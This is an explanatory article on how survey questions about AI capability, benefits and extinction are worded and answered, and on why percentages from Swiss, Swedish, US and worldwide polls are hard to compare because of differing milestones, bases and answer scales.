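# Survey questions about AI capability, benefits and human extinction, and how far answers can be compared across countries

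## What a survey question about AI consists of and how people answer it

Pollsters, universities and governments in many countries ask the public what it expects of artificial intelligence (AI). Some questions are about capability, meaning whether and when machines will surpass people. Others are about whether AI will do good, whether people should use technology to extend their abilities beyond what health requires (human enhancement), and whether AI could cause human extinction. Journalists and politicians quote the percentages and compare them between years and countries. But a gap between two percentages can have many causes besides a difference of opinion. The respondents may have read different definitions, chosen from different answers or answered in different languages. Pollsters may also have recruited the two groups in different ways, or interviewed one group after months of further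 news. To tell these causes apart, it helps to start with how one person answers one question.

### The parts of an item

An item is a single survey question as respondents see it, made up of the question text and a set of answer options called the response scale. Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025) give a Swiss example in *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*. They asked 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over whether, in the future, there will be "general-purpose applications with artificial intelligence" that are superior to humans "in most or almost all areas of life". Respondents could agree, disagree or say they did not know.

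The statement includes its own definition, which describes a version of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across most or all tasks. Surveys set different thresholds, and under the Swiss wording an AI that only matched people would not count.

The statement gives no time horizon beyond "the future". A second item, on how many years such applications would take to arrive, went only to people who had agreed with the statement. The first item therefore also served as a filter question, which determines who gets the next question. Filters change the base, meaning the group of respondents that a percentage refers to. The 45% who agreed are a share of all 1,078 respondents, while the 59% who expected AGI within five years are a share of only those who agreed, or about 27% of Swiss internet users. A third item, on what AGI would do to humanity if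 it existed, went to all respondents.

Headlines can easily omit which respondents a percentage is based on. Latzer and colleagues headed these results "Majority expects General Artificial Intelligence to emerge soon", but the majority is only of the believers. In its executive summary, the University of Zurich (2025) went further and reported that 45% believe generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, will soon evolve into AGI. The statement respondents agreed with mentions neither generative AI nor "soon".

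Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 US adults about much the same subject in a different way. They first defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each one. The definition gave the common-sense questions a travel agent would ask as an example, and excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. Respondents then used a slider from 0 to 100% to rate how likely such machines were within 10, 20 and 50 years, or chose "I don't know". There was no filter question, so the results are based on the whole sample. A Swiss respondent who agrees with a statement and an American who sets the ten-year slider at 60% are answering different kinds of question, so their answers cannot be converted to a common scale.

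### From question to answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, divides answering a survey question into four parts: comprehension, retrieval of relevant information, judgment, and response in the form the questionnaire allows. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller operations within these parts, including linking key terms to concepts, filling in missing details, estimating from partial recall and editing the answer before giving it. When people are asked how often they saw a doctor last year, the hard part is remembering, but questions about AI can cause problems earlier, at comprehension, because respondents may have different ideas of what AI is.

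When Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly a quarter of their sample in 2018 which technologies use AI, 64% picked social robots and only 29% picked Google Translate, which does use it. Pollsters can define AI for respondents, but this may make little difference to how they answer broad questions. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019 and deliberately left AI undefined, though they gave a much shorter questionnaire to anyone who had never heard of it. In their US pilot, people with and without a definition had answered the later questions similarly. Zhang and Dafoe likewise found no detectable difference when they replaced "AI" with "robots" in a statement about careful management. The definition probably matters more when it sets a threshold, as in the two items above, because respondents are then mostly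 judging that threshold.

Respondents cannot recall human extinction or the arrival of AGI, because neither has happened. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, compare retrieval to drawing a sample of one's own beliefs that overrepresents those that come to mind most easily. For AI, some of those beliefs may come from films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*. Many respondents have since used a chatbot, but that is experience of present tools, and how far it bears on AGI or extinction is disputed.

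The respondent then has to form a judgement from these fragments. Tourangeau and Rasinski favour an account in which people place each belief on a scale, weight it and combine the results, perhaps by something like averaging. This is harder when the question asks for a probability. People can judge the chance of rain from similar days in the past, but human extinction has no past cases to judge from, and the right figure may be tiny or unknowable. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect hurried respondents to rely on the most conspicuous standard of comparison. This is anchoring, in which a number or example pulls the answer towards it. In a questionnaire about AI, the anchor could be a percentage in the question or a pandemic mentioned shortly before.

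Finally, respondents have to fit their judgement to the answer options. On the scale that Zhang and Dafoe used for likelihoods, the lowest band was "less than 5%", which they coded as 2.5%. People who put a danger at one in a million and at one in thirty land in the same band, and the first person's answer enters the average 25,000 times too high. People with no judgement also need an option that fits. In a US poll by Brookings, 44% did not know or gave no answer when asked whether AI is a threat to human beings. In a 2015 Monmouth University telephone poll, only 1% did not know how worried they were about AI threatening the existence of the human race. The two polls asked different questions, but they also handled "don't know" differently, as Monmouth's interviewers recorded it only when someone volunteered it.

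The four steps are more a way to sort errors than a confirmed description of how people answer, and there is little direct evidence that respondents go through them in order. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concludes that the model still leads to useful research but neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. One supplement he recommends is the theory of satisficing, according to which tired or indifferent respondents skip part of the work and settle for an acceptable answer.

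### Answers made on the spot

Some respondents have no existing opinion on a question but answer it anyway. Tourangeau and Rasinski tested how they do this by asking about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. One group answered a block of questions about inflation immediately before the question on the bill. A second group got the same inflation questions scattered through the questionnaire, and the rest got neutral questions. After the block, 27.5% favoured the bill and 55% answered "don't know". The figures were 8.8% and 71% after the scattered questions, and 12.5% and 63% after the neutral ones. Respondents had apparently assumed that the bill was meant to reduce inflation and answered accordingly. When the experiment was repeated with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was.

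Questions about advanced AI seem open to the same influence. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents began by rating five global risks from a list that included weapons of mass destruction and epidemics. About half also read a short passage on an AI arms race that quoted a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. If the printed questionnaire follows the order of the interview, respondents gave their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence after this. Whether the passages affected the forecasts is an open question, but the raw data could settle it because the passages were assigned at random.

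Improvised answers are still useful because people base them on beliefs they already hold. The respondents who took the Monetary Control Bill to be about inflation were drawing on real views about inflation, and an earlier survey had already found more support for the bill among those most worried about rising prices. Researchers can likewise use improvised answers about AI to learn which beliefs people draw on when the subject comes up, and experiments with wording and order to learn which cues bring out which beliefs. News stories and election campaigns also present people with unfamiliar issues and supply cues, so a reaction in an interview may resemble one in public debate. Tourangeau and Rasinski accept that a question can even change someone's mind permanently, by making them see that a norm applies where they had not thought of it. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that any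 other questionnaire would have found the same percentage.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

A percentage also depends on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited, as when a pollster dials telephone numbers at random. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for money or points. Pollsters draw samples from it, commonly with quotas for age and gender. They separately choose the survey mode, which is whether people answer online, on paper, by telephone or face to face.

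Pollsters usually weight samples of either kind. If young men make up 10% of the population and 5% of the sample, each of them counts double. Weighting corrects imbalances only in the characteristics that the pollster weights on. If panel members are keener on technology than other people of the same age and schooling, weighting by age and schooling doesn't correct that difference. Weighting can also have very little effect. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, which drew on the opt-in panel of the polling firm YouGov, it changed the share giving each answer to the ten-year forecast by less than half a percentage point.

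Probability samples are rare in research on public opinion about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), draws on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023. Of the 112 surveys whose sampling it breaks down, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments, and 43% used online samples with neither. Academic surveys make up 92% of the database, so these shares may not hold for surveys by polling firms.

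Even a perfect random draw would give a slightly different percentage each time, and the margin of error puts a size on this. At the usual 95% confidence level it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share giving an answer and $n$ the number of people in the base. It is largest when $p$ is one half. For 1,078 people that gives 2.98 percentage points, exactly the figure that Latzer and colleagues report. For their follow-up item on dates, with a base of roughly 485, it would be about 4.5 points, and for the 46 respondents from Italian-speaking Switzerland about 14.

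The formula applies only if respondents were picked purely at random. The Swiss respondents came from two online panels, one whose members take part more out of interest and one whose members take part more for money, so 2.98 is a best case. Unequal weights and a complicated sample design also reduce precision. Monmouth University (2023) interviewed a probability sample of 805 US adults, for which the formula gives 3.5 points. After allowing for design effects, Monmouth reported 5.7 points, the margin for a simple random sample of about 300.

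The margin of error does not cover the effects of wording, definitions, question order or answer options. Monmouth warns in its notes that question wording can add error on top of sampling error. In the Monetary Control Bill experiment, support differed by almost 19 points depending on whether the inflation questions were placed together or apart. A larger sample would have reduced the margin of error without removing that effect.

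### A short history of the questions

In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good than harm, and Monmouth repeated the question in 2015 and 2023. Keeping the same wording lets researchers compare answers over time, but the wording can become outdated. The question still opens "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", although 60% of respondents in 2023 already knew of products such as ChatGPT.

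Before 2018, national surveys mostly covered general attitudes to AI. In the European Commission's 2017 Eurobarometer, for instance, respondents said whether they agreed that robots and AI require careful management. Zhang and Dafoe's survey, conducted in June 2018 and published in January 2019, was probably the first national questionnaire to cover advanced AI at length. It included questions on when such AI might arrive, whether people supported developing it, and how good or bad it would be for humanity, with possible human extinction at the bottom of the scale.

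Extinction items, which ask whether AI or anything else could cause the death of all humans, became common in 2023, although Monmouth had first asked about a threat to the human race eight years earlier. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults on topics including the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years. It aimed to replicate a recent YouGov poll in concept and also took ideas from Monmouth and a Harris-MITRE poll. Pollsters often base items on each other's, and the new versions may differ from the originals.

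The number of polls rose again in 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered daily life, education, medicine and jobs in a single national poll that April, and the Swiss interviews followed in the summer. Dreksler and colleagues had reviewed the field in January 2025, mainly for the United States and the United Kingdom, and they caution against applying the findings to other regions. They advise readers to read the full table rather than only the headline figure. In one British survey, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks, but the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal.

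The reviewers also found that most studies lacked established measures that researchers could reuse across surveys, and they knew of no US survey that had asked representative samples the same AI questions over the years. Perhaps the most thorough tracking survey they found was a German one, which polled a thousand respondents a month from 2020 to 2024 and ended just before the surge.

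## Asking whether and when AI will surpass people

A survey that asks whether and when AI will surpass people has to give respondents a milestone to judge, including what AI must surpass people at. National surveys have used milestones that sound alike but differ in how good the machines must be, what they must be good at and how many exceptions are allowed.

### Four milestones

The 2025 Swiss survey asked people whether they agreed that machines would become superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life. Those areas include friendship, sport and bringing up children as well as work, and respondents had to decide for themselves what superiority in friendship would mean. The word "most" makes the milestone easier to reach, because people can agree even if they think machines could never compete in some areas. Latzer and colleagues found that 45% agreed, 28% disagreed and 27% did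 not know. Agreement was more common among men (52%) than women (38%), and among people in their twenties (54%) than those aged 70 and over (35%).

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024 whether AI development would produce computers or robots able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". This milestone is lower than surpassing people because the machines only have to match them, and only at work, but higher because they must be able to do every job. Since the question mentions robots, it covers physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing. It also doesn't exclude jobs where customers want a person, so someone who thinks nobody will accept a robot priest could reasonably say no. Respondents had to choose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", with no "don't know" option, and 28.4% chose "will".

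Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 definition compares machines with the median human at economically relevant tasks, excluding those that law or custom reserves for people. That exclusion removes the objection about priests. The standard is also modest, since a machine slightly better than a typical translator would meet it at translation even if the best translators still beat it. In *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, Zhang and Dafoe give the median likelihood of such machines as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. These figures are probabilities, so the first does not mean that 54% of Americans expected such machines by 2028.

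The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, didn't define its terms in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It asked US adults when AGI, "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence" would arrive. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two. AGI usually means AI that is at least human-level, so it can't arrive three years before human-level AI. Respondents were probably reacting to the words themselves. "General" may suggest a chatbot that can talk about anything, and ChatGPT had come out only months earlier. The institute left the terms undefined on purpose, to get a baseline of what the public understands by them. The answers are useful for that, but of little use for learning when people expect AI to have any particular ability.

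| Survey | How good AI must be | At what | Exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2025 | Superior to humans | Most or almost all areas of life | Some, unspecified | 45% agree |
| Sweden, 2024 | As good as humans | All types of jobs | None | 28.4% say it will happen |
| US, Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Better than the median human | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Some, plus tasks reserved for humans | Median likelihood of 54% within 10 years |
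| US, AIMS, 2023 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Median of 2 years to AGI, 5 to human-level AI |

Defining each milestone separately can still produce inconsistent answers. In December 2023, predictions on Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts on questions with detailed criteria, implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI. The criteria for AGI on one question were apparently harder to meet than those for superintelligence on another.

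The share of people who expected the Swiss milestone was almost 17 points higher than the share who expected the Swedish one, even though the Swiss wording, "superior", sets a higher bar than the Swedish "as well as". The most likely explanation in the wording is that the Swiss question said "most" where the Swedish one said "all", but the Swiss survey also took place a year later and covered only internet users. Giving each wording to a random half of one sample would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

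### Superintelligence without human-level machines

The Swedish questionnaire also asked whether AI development would lead to superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control, and 33.9% of respondents answered that it would. Fewer expected machines that can do every job.

These answers look inconsistent. A superintelligent machine should be able to do any job a person can, so anyone who expects superintelligence should also expect machines that do all jobs. At least one respondent in twenty must have expected the first but not the second. The true share could be much higher, because the two percentages don't show how many people expected both. The same people answered both questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

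The dates help to explain it. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked everyone who expected a development when it would come. Adding up their time bands gives the share of respondents who expected each milestone by a given point:

| Expected within | Machines that do all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
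| 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

Fewer people expect superintelligence than human-level machines within any period up to 15 years, which is the logical order. By 20 years the two are level. Nearly all of the excess for superintelligence comes from the last band, "in more than 20 years", which 10.8% chose for superintelligence and 5.4% for machines that do all jobs.

The wording of the questions seems to explain this pattern better than confusion does. "All types of jobs" prompts people to look for an exception, and someone who finds one will say no for any date. "Superintelligent" has no stated threshold, so there is no obvious exception, and respondents who can't rule it out may put it in the distant future. A machine could also be out of control and brilliant at strategy and hacking but unable to cut hair, so respondents who pictured such a machine gave consistent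 answers.

The item also combines two claims, that the machines will be superintelligent and that people will lose control of them. Some respondents may have answered mainly the part about control. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis to sort respondents into groups with similar answers. In the group they call ambivalent, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, 70% a very large rise in unemployment and 69% a very large deterioration of democracy. In the optimistic group, the figures were 11%, 21% and 14%. People who expected one of these things tended to expect the others, so answers to the superintelligence item probably reflect general worry about AI as well as beliefs about what machines will be able to do. The researchers left the item on jobs out of this analysis because they saw it as neither good nor bad news, so it is unclear whether answers to it would have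 followed the same pattern.

Some of the inconsistency may still be real, since many respondents had probably never considered either question. To find out, pollsters could ask respondents who expect superintelligence, but not machines that do all jobs, which job they think machines would still be unable to do.

### Who is in the percentage

Latzer and colleagues put the question of when AGI would arrive only to the 45% of Swiss internet users who believed it would. Of these, 59% answered within five years, which is about 27% of all Swiss internet users. Another 11% of all users expected it in six to ten years and 7% later than that, while the remaining 55% disagreed or did not know. It is also defensible to leave out those who did not know, in which case 36% of the remaining 73% expected AGI within five years.

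Fors Connolly and colleagues did it differently. They counted everyone who answered "will not lead to" as "never" and put them in the same base as the people who gave a date. Their figure for machines that do all jobs within five years is 4.8%, but it would be a mistake to compare this with the Swiss 59%. On matching bases the results look like this:

| Share expecting the milestone within five years | Switzerland, 2025 | Sweden, 2024 |
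|---|---|---|
| Of those who expect it at all | 59% | 17% |
| Of those who took a side | 36% | 5% |
| Of all respondents | 27% | 4% |

The gap is 54 points in the mismatched comparison and between 22 and 42 points in the matched ones. The Swiss expected their milestone sooner than the Swedes expected theirs whichever base is used, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the base.

The choice of base can even reverse a comparison between groups. Latzer and colleagues report that regular users of generative AI expect AGI somewhat later than other people do. Their comparison covers only people who expect AGI at all, among whom 56% of regular users and 63% of others expected it within five years. But regular users were also much more likely to expect AGI at all, by 55% to 38%. Multiplying the two figures shows that 31% of all regular users expected AGI within five years, compared with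 24% of all other people. These numbers are more useful for most purposes, because people who do not expect AGI at all also have a view on whether it is coming soon.

With such problems in mind, Fors Connolly and colleagues calculate percentages from all respondents, including those who answer "never", which they regard as a legitimate answer to the question of when. They argue that comparisons between scenarios would mislead if each percentage covered only the people who thought that scenario would happen. Their data support this. Within five years, 22% of all respondents expected very significant medical advances and 13% expected a very large deterioration of democracy. Among only those who thought each scenario would ever happen, the figures were 27% for medicine and 33% for democracy. The medical figure changes little because most respondents believed in the advances, including many who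 expected them to take longer than five years.

Counting "never" has drawbacks too. Respondents counted this way had ticked "will not lead to" in a question about "the future". Some may have been thinking only of their own lifetimes, and others may have been unsure, since there was no "don't know" option. The base also leaves out respondents who said yes but gave no date, while keeping those who said no. For the item on jobs, the base was 938 of the 1,026 respondents. If the other 88 had all said yes and skipped the date, the share who said yes would be 34.5% instead of 28.4%. This is an upper limit, because many of them probably skipped the item altogether.

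Including "never" in the base also makes the dates harder to summarise in words. The Swedish study's abstract gives the public's expectation for AGI as "beyond 20 years", which is true only if "never" counts as later than 20 years. Of the people who gave a date, 19% chose more than 20 years, and the most common answer was six to ten years.

In one follow-up question, all Swiss respondents, including those who did not believe in AGI, assessed how it would affect humanity if it existed. Of the answers, 60% were negative, 24% neutral and 17% positive. Among regular users of generative AI, 49% answered negatively, against 71% of other people. The "if" lets sceptics answer, though they have to imagine something they consider unreal. Latzer and colleagues head their summary with the claim that a majority expects AGI soon, "with negative consequences". That heading combines believers' answers to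 one question with everyone's answers to another, and at most 27% of respondents can have expected both AGI within five years and harm from it.

### Tasks or occupations, dates or probabilities

AI researchers' answers also depend on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The forecasts are now dated, but the questionnaire included experiments on wording, and those results are still useful.

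Some participants forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined more strictly than Zhang and Dafoe had, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to ignore the advantages of simply being human, as on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines that can do all tasks by 2047, but of machines that can do all occupations only by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

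Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69 years between these dates. Only the participants asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, those asked about occupations had forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then an occupation they expected to be among the last. They may have anchored on the date they gave for that last occupation. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their own item closely resembles the question on occupations, and that this may have made the Swedes more sceptical.

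Trends also depend on which milestone a survey asks about. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2061 to 2060, while the date for all occupations moved from 2136 to 2164. A journalist in 2022 could have reported either that researchers had hardly changed their minds or that they now expected full automation almost three decades later. In 2023 both dates moved earlier, so either wording supports the conclusion that researchers had come to expect faster progress that year.

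Another experiment varied the question format. Half of the participants received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability for each. The answers of participants who supplied years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years, while the answers of those who supplied probabilities put it at 34. The two formats should give similar results, since someone who sees a 50% chance within 17 years should give a little over 50% for 20 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later dates when participants supplied probabilities.

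These results bear on Zhang and Dafoe's well-known finding that the public expects advanced AI much sooner than researchers do. When they combined their respondents' answers using the 2016 researcher survey's method, they got a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The more likely reason for the gap is that the researchers were given a stricter definition. The question format is unlikely to be the reason, because the public was asked about fixed periods, which produce later dates among researchers.

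Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the difference in definitions explains the gap between the public's forecasts and the researchers', because they think 35 years is too large a gap for a definition to cause. They also report similar results from a 2017 pilot that they say used the researchers' definition. Neither argument is strong. Grace and colleagues later found a gap almost twice as large between two milestones that mean nearly the same thing. And the definition that Zhang and Dafoe print from the pilot describes AI that performs as successfully as "the average human", which is a lower standard than the researchers' definition. In the main survey, the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering read the same definition as everyone else and gave a median probability of 50% by 2028, close to the public's 54%. That doesn't settle the matter, because people with these degrees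 aren't necessarily AI researchers.

Some differences remain when everyone answers the same questions. In all three researcher surveys, participants with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

Newer forecasts are much earlier than 2047. In April 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2031, according to Fors Connolly and colleagues. Part of the difference may be because Metaculus participants are volunteers interested in forecasting and the site uses its own criteria for AGI. By August 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic were asking about deadlines one and four years away.

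### Milestones that wear out

Survey questions about AI go out of date as AI improves. Zhang and Dafoe illustrated their definition with the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. Chatbots now routinely handle such questions, so a respondent who judged by the example might conclude that AI has passed the milestone, although the definition requires far more. The definition also refers to tasks that are economically relevant "today" and to the median human "today". A pollster who reused it word for word in 2026 would be asking about a different economy, in which machines already do some of the old tasks.

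A milestone can become outdated within months. Grace and colleagues mention that in April 2024 the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, still described AI as trailing people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. This preserves the series, but participants who think AI can already do a task still have to answer with dates and probabilities. Someone who answers "one year" in both 2016 and 2023 has moved the forecast from 2017 to 2024 without changing their mind about how close the task is. This may have contributed to the odd result that, for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, the more recent forecasts were later.

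Questions for the public have the same weakness. The Swiss statement begins "In the future, there will be", and the shortest interval on the Swedish scale is "less than 1 year". Someone who thinks that AI has already surpassed people can't answer either question accurately. If they disagree with the Swiss statement because the event is not in the future, they are grouped with sceptics who hold the opposite view. If they agree with it, or pick the shortest Swedish interval, they are grouped with people who think it hasn't happened yet. The problem was probably small in Sweden in 2024, when 0.7% chose less than a year for machines that do all jobs, but it grows as AI becomes more capable.

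An answer option such as "it has already happened" would fix this. The main objection is that listing the option makes it look reasonable, and that anyone impressed by a chatbot could choose it if the questionnaire doesn't define "human-level AI". But if a fifth of respondents thought human-level AI already existed, researchers would learn how low those people set the threshold and could analyse their other answers separately.

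The new option would also make results harder to compare with earlier years. To measure the effect of the change, pollsters can give the old options to a random half of the sample and the new ones to the other half for one round. Pollsters who want to track opinion over many years will need such methods. Anthropic polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for its Public Record survey and plans to repeat it regularly, changing the scope as new topics come up.

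### Concrete tasks and fixed dates

Pollsters can also ask about particular tasks instead of using general terms. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 39% of the US adults they surveyed and 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, respondents judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents were asked to consider only technical ability, regardless of whether companies would use it. They could also answer that AI can already do a task.

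The two groups gave largely similar ratings of what AI could do at the time, which would have been unlikely if they had understood the tasks very differently. The gap for 2030 therefore looks like a real difference in how fast they expect AI to improve. Still, agreement about emails does not guarantee that both groups picture the same thing when they read "Nobel-level".

The percentages have different bases here too. Half of the 10,980 adults answered about 2030, and the other half answered about 2027. The adults could also choose "don't know", which 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If the share for the Nobel question was in that range, the 39% corresponds to between 31% and 34% of the adults who received it. The 1,334 staff could not choose "don't know", though they could skip questions. Even if a fifth of them would have chosen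 it, and all of them had instead said yes, about 70% would still have expected the discovery. The missing option therefore doesn't explain the gap between the groups, though it might have explained a gap of five or ten points.

Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs. Over half of the AI company's staff thought that by 2030 AI could take on 80% or more of their current work, compared with only 5% of US workers. Because jobs differ, each respondent was judging a different milestone. The company's employees may do more work that suits AI than nurses or builders do, so part of the gap may reflect their jobs rather than different expectations about AI.

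"Nobel-level discovery" is more concrete than AGI, but respondents can still interpret it differently. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. One respondent might count the predicted structures as discoveries by AI, while another might credit the people who built the system.

The pollsters put the same questions to 7,613 US adults in September 2026, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in a month. With thousands of respondents, sampling error alone would not usually produce a five-point change. But this was the largest change on any of the questions, and when there are many questions, at least one is likely to change substantially by chance. Asking about a fixed year makes surveys easier to compare than asking about "within five years", because the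 deadline stays the same. People will be able to check the forecasts in 2031 if they can agree on which discoveries count.

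## Asking about the benefits of AI and about human enhancement

Someone can expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think it will do more harm than good, so pollsters ask about benefit separately from capability. Some offer a single scale from harm to good, or a choice between help and harm. Others ask people to rate risk and benefit one at a time, or they add up the answers to a series of statements. A person who sees both high risk and high benefit can look neutral on a single scale, while separate ratings would show both views.

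### One scale from harm to good

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and asked whether, considering the further development of AI, "the benefits outweigh the risks, or the risks outweigh the benefits". Respondents chose a number from 1 (risks definitely outweigh benefits) to 7 (benefits definitely outweigh risks).

This item measures only the balance between risks and benefits. A person who expects AI to cure cancer and put millions out of work might choose 4, and so might a person who thinks AI is a fad that will change very little, or one who has no view. In the British survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, the 43% who thought risks and benefits were equal could have included all three kinds of people, who would probably react very differently to a new law on AI.

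Palm and colleagues also asked how concerned people were about eight possible outcomes, such as fake photos in an election campaign or robots caring for the elderly. More religious respondents were more concerned, but they were no more likely to think that the risks outweigh the benefits after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as gender and education. Asking only whether the risks outweigh the benefits would have suggested that religion made no difference.

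### "Mostly help" or "mostly harm"

The polling firm Gallup conducts the World Risk Poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covers 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Interviewers asked whether AI would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country" in the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said mostly help, 28% said mostly harm, 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know. The other 3% presumably said "neither" or refused, since the foundation lists both among the answers.

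Because of the word "mostly", people who think AI will do only good give the same answer as people who think it will do slightly more good than harm. People who expect a lot of good and a lot of harm have to decide which is larger or avoid answering.

Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, analysed the 2019 round, which had 154,195 respondents in 142 countries. The table below shows some of their regional results. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out everyone who did not choose between help and harm.

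| Region, 2019 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither | Don't know | Help, as a share of help and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 12% | 18% | 84% |
| Africa | 41% | 31% | 16% | 12% | 57% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0% | 47% |
| Europe | 38% | 43% | 15% | 5% | 47% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 21% | 17% | 60% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 17% | 19% | 48% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 19% | 6% | 35% |

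Africans and North Americans were equally likely to answer "mostly help", but North Americans were far more likely to expect harm. Southeast Asians look less optimistic than North Americans in the first column and more optimistic in the last, because 38% of them chose neither help nor harm. A country's rank by share of optimists therefore depends partly on how willing its people are to give an opinion.

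The two rounds are also hard to compare with each other. In 2019 the question was about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", often known as artificial intelligence. The 2021 question, as the foundation prints it, uses only the term "artificial intelligence". The worldwide results hardly changed, from 40% help and 30% harm to 39% and 28%, but the balance reversed in Europe and Africa. In 2019 more Europeans expected harm than help, while in 2021 more expected help in Northern and Western Europe, Southern Europe, and Eastern Europe. In Africa, more people expected help than harm in 2019, but in 2021 more expected harm in Northern Africa, Southern Africa, Eastern Africa, and Central and Western Africa.

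Opinion may really have changed during the pandemic, but the wording may also have affected the answers. The mention of thinking robots may have alarmed Europeans, while people who had never heard of artificial intelligence may have found a robot easier to picture than the term alone. These explanations are guesses, and the list of countries also changed.

Neudert and colleagues overinterpret the item when they present the results as attitudes to AI decision making and warn that public agencies will struggle to win citizens over. Respondents judged whether thinking machines would help people in their country. Someone could expect large benefits from factory robots and still object to an algorithm deciding who gets a welfare payment.

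### Rating risk and benefit separately

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 German adults to rate risk and benefit separately. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from promoting innovation to deciding about our death, and showed each respondent 15 of them at random. For each statement, people rated how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

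On average, the statements scored +13 for likelihood, +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 overall. The separate ratings can show why people like or dislike something. Respondents thought it fairly safe for AI to create valuable works of art (−11 for risk), but also useless (−38 for usefulness). They rated AI as a conversation partner in elderly care about as low for risk (−6), yet its overall rating (+18) was among the best of the 71 statements. A question about risk alone would have shown little difference between the two.

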